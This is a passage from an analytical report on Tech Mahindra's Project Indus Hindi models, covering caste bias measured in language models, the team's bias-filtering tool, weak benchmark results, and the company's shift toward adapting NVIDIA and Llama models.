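The evidence of stereotyping is much stronger, but it does not fit the phrase "another country's biases". Caste is an Indian hierarchy, and a model that repeats caste prejudice most likely learned it from text about India.

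Researchers have measured caste and religious bias in language models since at least 2023. According to *Indian-BhED* (2023), GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 preferred stereotypical sentences to their opposites 63% to 79% of the time on caste and 69% to 72% on religion. The questions in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) hint at a person's caste through characteristics without naming it, and some leave out the information needed to answer. A model should decline to guess on those questions, and it gets a positive score if its guesses lean towards the stereotype. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.60 on them for caste, higher than for any other kind of identity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the question did contain the answer, caste scores fell to 0.14 or less, so the models relied on caste mainly when they lacked other information.

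Anthropic and Google therefore seem to have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Speakers of smaller languages may benefit less. ThePrint's *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026), a Bloomberg column, notes that safety training tends to be less effective when people use a low-resource language.

Newer models show large differences too. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) wrote 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish in which a technology worker or graduate asks what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make or what fee to charge. They held qualifications fixed and changed one label at a time, such as caste, religion or home region. Across nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Indian-built Sarvam 105B, the figures for two otherwise identical people differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the gap between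 salaries of Rs 900,000 and Rs 1.1 million.

The average also covers gender, disability and city or village residence, and it counts gaps in either direction, so it does not by itself show that lower castes get lower figures. A low forecast could also accurately describe an unfair market, because Indian workers of different castes earn different wages even when their education and experience match. Accuracy is a much weaker defence when the user asks what counter-offer to make, because a low suggestion helps preserve the wage gap.

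Building a model in India does not solve this. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of how models judge marriage matches, found caste effects in the Indian model BharatGPT. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five older models, three of them trained specially on Indian languages, on paired sentences about groups in Goa. In English, all five preferred caste stereotypes 53.5% to 67.3% of the time, although only three results were statistically significant. The paper attributes the pattern to Indian web text. Aindriya Barua, who built a hate-speech detector for Indian languages, says in BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech's Language Models*, "Any model will reproduce the same biases that exist in the real world".

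An Indian team does have one advantage in that it is more likely to look for caste bias. Nair and colleagues point out that most existing tests use Western categories and miss caste. Officials have also told the model builders that the government supports to make reducing bias a top priority before release, naming caste, religion and food practices, according to Open Source For You's *IndiaAI Pushes Open Source LLMs With Strict Bias Checks*. Tech Mahindra is one of those builders.

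### The Indus bias tool

Malhotra's remedy was to clean the training text. In 2023 he told Analytics India Magazine that the team would combine human annotation with automatic techniques to remove racial, ethnic and gender bias. By early 2024 the team had a tool that flagged nine kinds of bias in text. People had labelled 70,000 to 80,000 sentences, which the team used to build a program that classified the rest. According to the model card for Makers Lab's *Indus-1.1B-IT*, the team used the tool to find and remove biased language before training. In 2026 Tech Mahindra gave the number of kinds of bias as ten.

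Neither the 2024 interview nor the card lists the nine kinds or gives the tool's error rate, and even a low error rate matters in a collection this large. Suppose the text held 1.1 billion sentences, roughly equivalent to 22 billion tokens, and 1% of them were biased. A tool that caught 90% of the biased sentences would leave 1.1 million in the text. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would delete nearly 11 million of them, more than the 9.9 million biased sentences it caught. The harmless text it deleted could include news reports about violence against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, since those reports share much of their vocabulary with anti-Dalit abuse.

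Deleting sentences also adds no knowledge, so a model could not learn what *hari ba* means from any filter. The team instead relied on its dialect text for local knowledge, and it fine-tuned the model on material about Indian culture, politics and society. The card does not give the size of that material.

Another problem is that the English text the team translated into Hindi can remain American in content. A passage about American tax returns keeps its subject in translation, and a filter for offensive language wouldn't remove it. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, argue that models trained on translated English miss Indian cultural nuances. Translation can also add bias. In their example, "I went to a movie yesterday with my friend" doesn't specify the sex of either person, but the Hindi versions have to. A program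 that always chose men would overrepresent men in the training text. Still, a passage on algebra or chemistry loses little by being translated from English.

Much depends on who labels the sentences. *Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024) reports that existing methods for finding gender-biased sentences in Hindi worked so poorly that the researchers collected examples from rural and low-income women. Karya held workshops where people completed prompts such as "When my husband said ___, I didn't like it", to learn what bias meant to them. Dialects make the task harder. In *AmchiBias*, the specially trained Indian models showed less caste bias in Konkani than in English, possibly because Konkani speakers have their own caste names, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin. A tool trained on standard Hindi could similarly overlook local insults if they use words specific to a dialect. Malhotra was right to include human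 reviewers, but he did not explain in either interview who they were or whether any spoke a dialect.

There is still a good argument for cleaning the training text. In *Sima AIunty*, telling Llama to ignore caste reduced its preference for same-caste matches, but its ratings still depended on how close the two castes were in the hierarchy. The paper suggests that the model probably acquired this pattern in pre-training, its first and broadest stage of learning, and that later training only masks it. If so, Malhotra chose the right stage to act.

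The Indus model card still includes a warning that the model's output "may include disturbing and harmful stereotypes". Many model cards contain the same sentence, so it is weak evidence that the cleaning tool failed. The card also describes any such stereotype as "coincidental", which is hard to accept because the model learns from what people have written. The card includes no test of bias from before or after the cleaning. Outsiders can download Indus and ask it about caste, but only Makers Lab has the uncleaned text needed to train a second copy and measure what the tool changed.

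## What the Indus models achieved and the turn to adapted models, 2024 to 2026

Tech Mahindra (2024) announced the first Indus model on 28 June 2024 as its "indigenous foundational model". The model had 1.2 billion parameters, and Malhotra's team built all of it, starting with the tokenizer. According to Makers Lab, the design resembles GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The team trained it on 48 GPUs at a government computing centre.

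Accounts of the cost differ. Intel reported a team of 15 and a budget of $150,000 in an August 2024 white paper. Its case study six months later put total spending at $400,000, which may include work done after the launch. Even the higher figure is only 4% of the $10 million in Altman's version of the 2023 quarrel.

Computing time probably accounted for little of the money. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 22 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. The 48 GPUs could do that in about nine hours at a third of their top speed. Most of the budget presumably went on people, data and earlier attempts.

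### Cheap hardware as part of access

Malhotra wanted Indus to run without GPUs. "Not many customers, whether enterprises or young innovators, can sustain GPUs," he told Intel in 2025. He added that India could become a producer of technology, rather than just a consumer, only "with frugality". This extends his argument about language, because a model that understands a farmer's dialect doesn't help the farmer if nobody nearby can afford to run it. Malhotra imagined a PC in a village community centre where children could ask questions in their own dialect. Once installed, the model would need no internet connection and have no per-token fees. Intel sells the processors that would run the model instead of GPUs, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the idea.

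In Intel's test, Indus produced about 34 tokens a second without a GPU. That is roughly 15 to 30 Hindi words a second, depending on the estimate of its tokenizer's efficiency, and faster than people read. But the test machine was a server with two 60-core processors and 512 GB of memory. A PC could hold the model, since 1.2 billion parameters at two bytes each take up only 2.4 GB, but Intel published no speeds for a PC. Sharing a server also causes delays. When Intel sent 100 requests at once to a cloud server, one in ten waited at least 17 seconds for the first token.

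### Scores close to guessing

The model was cheap and fast, but it did poorly on standard tests. The table compares Makers Lab's published scores with what a person would get by guessing.

| Test | Language | Indus (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Hindi | 36.2 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | Hindi | 21.7 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | English | 22.7 | 25 |
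| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | English | 23.1 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | English | 25.0 | 25 |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | English | 49.6 | 50 |

Only the Hindi ARC-Easy score is clearly better than guessing. The English scores are a poor measure of a model meant for Hindi, but the Hindi ARC-Challenge score is a more serious weakness.

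Malhotra told Intel that Indus "delivered competitive performance" on Indic Eval, the suite that includes the two Hindi tests, despite being much smaller than the models his team compared it with, which he did not name. The claim may be true of early Hindi models. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on another Hindi version of ARC of 25.5% for Airavata and 25.9% for Gajendra, which both have 7 billion parameters. The most comparable Indus score, adjusted for answer length, is 24.7%. Indus therefore roughly matched models six times its size, but all three scored close to what guessing would produce. Malhotra also said that Indus "performed well" on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which the published scores contradict.

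Multiple-choice tests may underrate a model built to write text, and Indus is unsuited to "multiple Q&A" according to its model card. But Indus also made plain errors in at least four of the nine written answers that Intel printed to illustrate the model's speed, though the Hindi is mostly fluent. It named Ashoka as the founder of the Maurya dynasty, instead of Ashoka's grandfather, and Akbar as the first Mughal emperor, instead of Babur. It described the demon king Ravana as an avatar of Vishnu, although in the Ramayana Vishnu's avatar Rama kills him. It wrote that Jesus was born in Persia and lived for about 15,000 years. Three of these four answers concern Indian history or Hindu epic, where a Hindi-first model ought to be strongest.

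The model card reports no test in any dialect, and Intel's questions are all in standard Hindi, so neither source gives evidence that Indus could answer a question in Bhojpuri, let alone in 37 dialects. The team could have tested this at little expense by having native speakers translate a few hundred ARC-Easy questions into Bhojpuri or Magahi and comparing the scores with those in Hindi.

In 2026, Malhotra's colleague Prabhjinder Bedi claimed much more, writing for Tech Mahindra that Indus achieved "92% accuracy in Hindi", against a "global benchmark" of 70%. He did not name the test, the version of Indus or the models behind the 70%, so the claim has no visible support. Bedi also reported 3.8 million queries a month from banks, healthcare providers and government bodies, or about 1.5 a second. That would be real use, but the figure does not show how many people wrote in a dialect or got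 a correct answer.

### From building to adapting

Early in 2024, Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine that most Indian models were built on existing ones, and presented Indus as an exception. Indus stopped being an exception within four months of its launch. In October 2024, Dhupar of the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* that Tech Mahindra was developing Indus 2.0 with an NVIDIA Hindi model.

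NVIDIA had made that Hindi model from a multilingual one with 15 billion parameters. It first pruned the larger model to 4 billion parameters by removing the parts that contribute least. It also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. The training text was half English and half Hindi, and some of the Hindi was synthetic text generated by a model. Tech Mahindra then added its own fine-tuning data.

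The switch probably improved Indus a lot. NVIDIA's Hindi model scored 35.8% on the ARC questions that Singh and colleagues used, and had the highest average on Hindi multiple-choice tests among the models they tested with up to 10 billion parameters. But Dhupar gave no scores for Indus 2.0, in Hindi or any dialect. When Intel published Malhotra's "beacon to the world" remark in February 2025, his pride in not having used ChatGPT or Llama applied only to the first Indus.

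The next version of Indus had government backing. In September 2025, the government added eight developers, including Tech Mahindra, to the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* describes their task as developing "homegrown foundational" models. On 20 February 2026, Tech Mahindra launched an education model with 8 billion parameters, which Elets News Network's *Tech Mahindra Launches Hindi-First Education LLM at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) presented as a scaled-up version of the first Indus.

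Tech Mahindra's own descriptions leave it unclear whether the company trained this model from scratch. One of its pages describes an Indian model "built from scratch getting transformed into an education LLM". Its press release mentions Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, only as something the company was "exploring" for later versions. But Puri, who works for NVIDIA, wrote in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* that Tech Mahindra had already built the model "with Nemotron", generated synthetic data and carried out supervised fine-tuning (training on example questions and answers). The same article describes models from Sarvam and BharatGen as built from scratch, but not Tech Mahindra's.

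Tech Mahindra also appears to have had too little data to train a model of this size from scratch. At the first Indus's ratio of 18 tokens per parameter, it would have needed nearly 150 billion tokens. It had 22 billion from the first model and reported half a billion synthetic ones. So the company almost certainly adapted an existing model.

It has not confirmed which one. Particle.news' *Tech Mahindra and NVIDIA Launch Hindi-First Education LLM Under Project Indus*, a news aggregator page, mentions a single report that names Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This could fit Puri's account, because NVIDIA adapted that Llama model to make one of its 8-billion-parameter Nemotron models. If the report is right, Indus now depends on the model family that Malhotra was once proud of avoiding.

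### What synthetic text can add

Tech Mahindra used the half a billion tokens of synthetic text to make up for scarce data in "select languages". That is a lot of text for a small language. If a tenth of it were in Maithili, that would be more than three times AI4Bharat's verified Maithili collection.

A model with a poor grasp of Maithili writes poor Maithili, perhaps Hindi with a few Maithili endings, and the next model trained on that text learns it as correct. The risk is smaller for school subjects, where a clumsy explanation of friction can still be correct, than for preserving a dialect, where the wording itself matters. Native speakers could check a sample, but neither NVIDIA's account nor Tech Mahindra's mentions such a check.

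### The Nemotron 3.5 Lightning evaluation

Malhotra's fullest account of the new method is Tech Mahindra's *Hybrid AI Architectures for Multilingual Education*, which he wrote with his colleagues Rahul Marathe and Neeraj Narwade. NVIDIA had given them early access to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model, and NVIDIA (2026) dates its preview version to 11 August 2026. The three wanted to know whether the model could affordably teach India's national school curriculum in several languages.

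The model's design reduces computation in two ways. Its roughly 30 billion parameters are divided among many small networks, called experts, and it uses only a few experts, or about 3 billion parameters, for each token. It also uses Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size, in place of some of the usual attention layers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. When a conversation doubles in length, the computation for attention roughly quadruples but for Mamba only doubles, which helps with long tutoring sessions.

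All 30 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, and they take up about 15 GB even when compressed to four bits each. That is six times as much as the first Indus needed, and the article reports no test without a GPU. The model may be cheap for a company that serves thousands of pupils at once, but it is less suited to the village PC.

The team first ran a pilot with 1,000 samples on a desktop machine. It then fine-tuned the model on 112,000 educational records, or 57.88 million tokens, using NVIDIA H200 hardware. This took 892 training steps and nearly 13 hours. The model reached 87.61% "token accuracy".

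The 87.61% figure is token accuracy, the share of tokens in the reference answers that the model predicted correctly, not the share of questions it answered correctly. To measure it, a program gives the model a question and the start of a reference answer, and checks whether the model predicts the next token. The program then supplies the correct token, whatever the model predicted, and repeats the check for the next one. The model therefore never writes an answer of its own. If the reference answer is "force = 2 × 5 = 10 newtons", a model that predicts everything except the "10" scores well but gets the answer wrong. A model that would give a correct answer in different words would score badly. The pilot reached 98.92%, probably because the model had gone through the same 1,000 samples three times.

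The team also assessed whether answers were correct, in the right language and in the right script, but published no scores for these, so its findings are general observations. The model reasoned well in physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology. The quality of its language was best in English and Hindi, and encouraging in Sanskrit, Nepali and Maithili, which share Hindi's script. In languages with less data or other scripts, it sometimes answered in a neighbouring language or mixed languages and scripts. Fine-tuning improved factual accuracy in Dogri and Kashmiri.

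Malhotra and his co-authors treat this as a problem of language rather than knowledge. The distinction is useful for developers, but a child who gets a sound explanation in the wrong language may learn nothing from it. The article names only scheduled languages, so it does not mention Bhojpuri or Magahi.

Malhotra and his co-authors conclude that better data, tokenizer coverage and tuning for each language "may deliver greater gains than increasing model scale alone". This is plausible for the wrong-language problem, but they tested only one size of model, so their experiment can't settle it. Results from Singh and colleagues suggest that size matters a great deal for knowledge. On Hindi MMLU, Llama 3.1 scored 42.9% with 8 billion parameters and 63.9% with 70 billion. Adapting the slightly older Llama 3 8B to Hindi raised its score only from 38.5% to 43.0%.

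### The Nanda models

That adapted model is Nanda-10B. Singh and colleagues, who work at the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and at two companies, also built a larger one, Nanda-87B, from Llama 3.1 70B. The two models are good evidence of what thorough adaptation can do.

The team first added Hindi tokens equal to about 20% of Llama's vocabulary. This cut the average number of tokens per Hindi word from 2.61 to 1.19 and left English at 1.35. The team set each new token's starting values to the average of those of the five existing tokens closest in meaning. It then froze Llama's original layers and inserted a new layer after every four. At first the new layers passed their input on unchanged, so the enlarged model behaved like the original. The team trained the new layers on 65 billion Hindi tokens and an equal amount of English, to teach the model Hindi without overwriting its earlier training.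 Finally, it fine-tuned both models to follow instructions and answer safely.

The table compares each Nanda model with the Llama model it came from, on tests in Hindi. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Nanda-10B | Llama 3.1 70B | Nanda-87B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 38.5 | 43.0 | 63.9 | 50.1 |
| Indian medicine, finance, farming and law (%) | 30.8 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 47.1 |
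| Safe answers to prompts by native speakers (%) | 77.1 | 89.3 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 23.1 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 35.8 |

Both Nanda models improved on Indian subjects and on safety. But Nanda-87B lost almost 14 points on MMLU, and Nanda-10B became much worse at translation, partly because its developers had left translation out of its fine-tuning. When GPT-4o compared answers to 80 open-ended questions in Hindi, it rated Nanda-10B's answer higher 63 times and Llama's 10 times. On the English versions, it rated Llama's answer higher 53 times and Nanda-10B's three times. So adaptation greatly improved the models' written Hindi but made their English noticeably worse.

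MBZUAI's *Building an AI model that actually speaks Hindi* (2026) argues that adapting an English-centric model with translation or light tuning is not enough. The Lightning evaluation fits that view. Tech Mahindra's team trained on less than a thousandth as many tokens as were used for Nanda's Hindi training, and its article mentions no change to the tokenizer. Training on more text might fix some of the wrong-language answers, but few Indian languages have anything like 65 billion tokens of text.

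### Whether to build or adapt

Soket.ai, an Indian company, trains its own models with NVIDIA's open software while keeping, in Puri's words, "full control over the model's data, design and life cycle". That control should matter to Malhotra, because his remedy for bias was to clean the text before training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on more than 20 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many as the first Indus was trained on. Tech Mahindra could not filter that text and can clean only what it adds.

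Control over a model also protects access to it. Shaastra reports that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, which led many in India to call for independent AI. That month Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, argued in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) that India must invest in its own models, computing power and talent. Open-weight models are safer than hosted ones in this respect, because nobody can switch off a copy that Tech Mahindra has already downloaded. But NVIDIA or Meta could stop releasing new ones, and a country that had only adapted models would have few people who knew how to build a replacement.

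That independence is expensive, however. According to Inc42, a consortium led by IIT Bombay has Rs 988.6 crore (roughly $110 million) for its work on a trillion-parameter model. This is more than 250 times what Tech Mahindra had spent on Indus by early 2025. The independence is also incomplete, since Sarvam trained its models from scratch but used NVIDIA chips and some of NVIDIA's data.

Sushant Sachdeva, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for adapting existing models in Storyboard18's *India should prioritise Indic AI models over foundational ones, says OpenAI researcher* (2026). He said that building foundation models takes a lot of capital and puts India in direct competition with the leading companies, while developers can serve India's languages by building on public models and data. OpenAI would benefit from having fewer rivals, but Kalika Bali had argued much the same in 2023. Adapting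 also avoids having to teach a model physics again from scarce Hindi text. The Lightning evaluation supports this, since the model still understood the subjects even where its language was poor.

Bedi argued in Tech Mahindra's article that developers cannot achieve inclusion by "retrofitting global models with translation layers alone". He is right about translation layers, but the Nanda team changed the tokenizer and the model itself. When Bedi wrote this, Tech Mahindra had been adapting NVIDIA's models for over a year.

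A well-funded national project has good reasons to build a Hindi model from scratch. For the dialects, adapting an existing model is the better choice, because nobody has enough Bhojpuri or Magahi text to train a capable one from scratch. Malhotra was therefore right to switch to adaptation. In the Lightning article, he and his co-authors describe adaptation as part of the strategy behind Project Indus, but they do not mention that the project initially rejected it.

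Indian developers may soon be able to adapt models built in India. *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) describes a service that lets other organisations fine-tune Sarvam's own base models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Sarvam trained them on 2 trillion tokens and planned a general release for late 2026. They cover just over ten Indian languages, so a team that wanted a model for Bhojpuri or Kangri would probably still have to collect the text itself.
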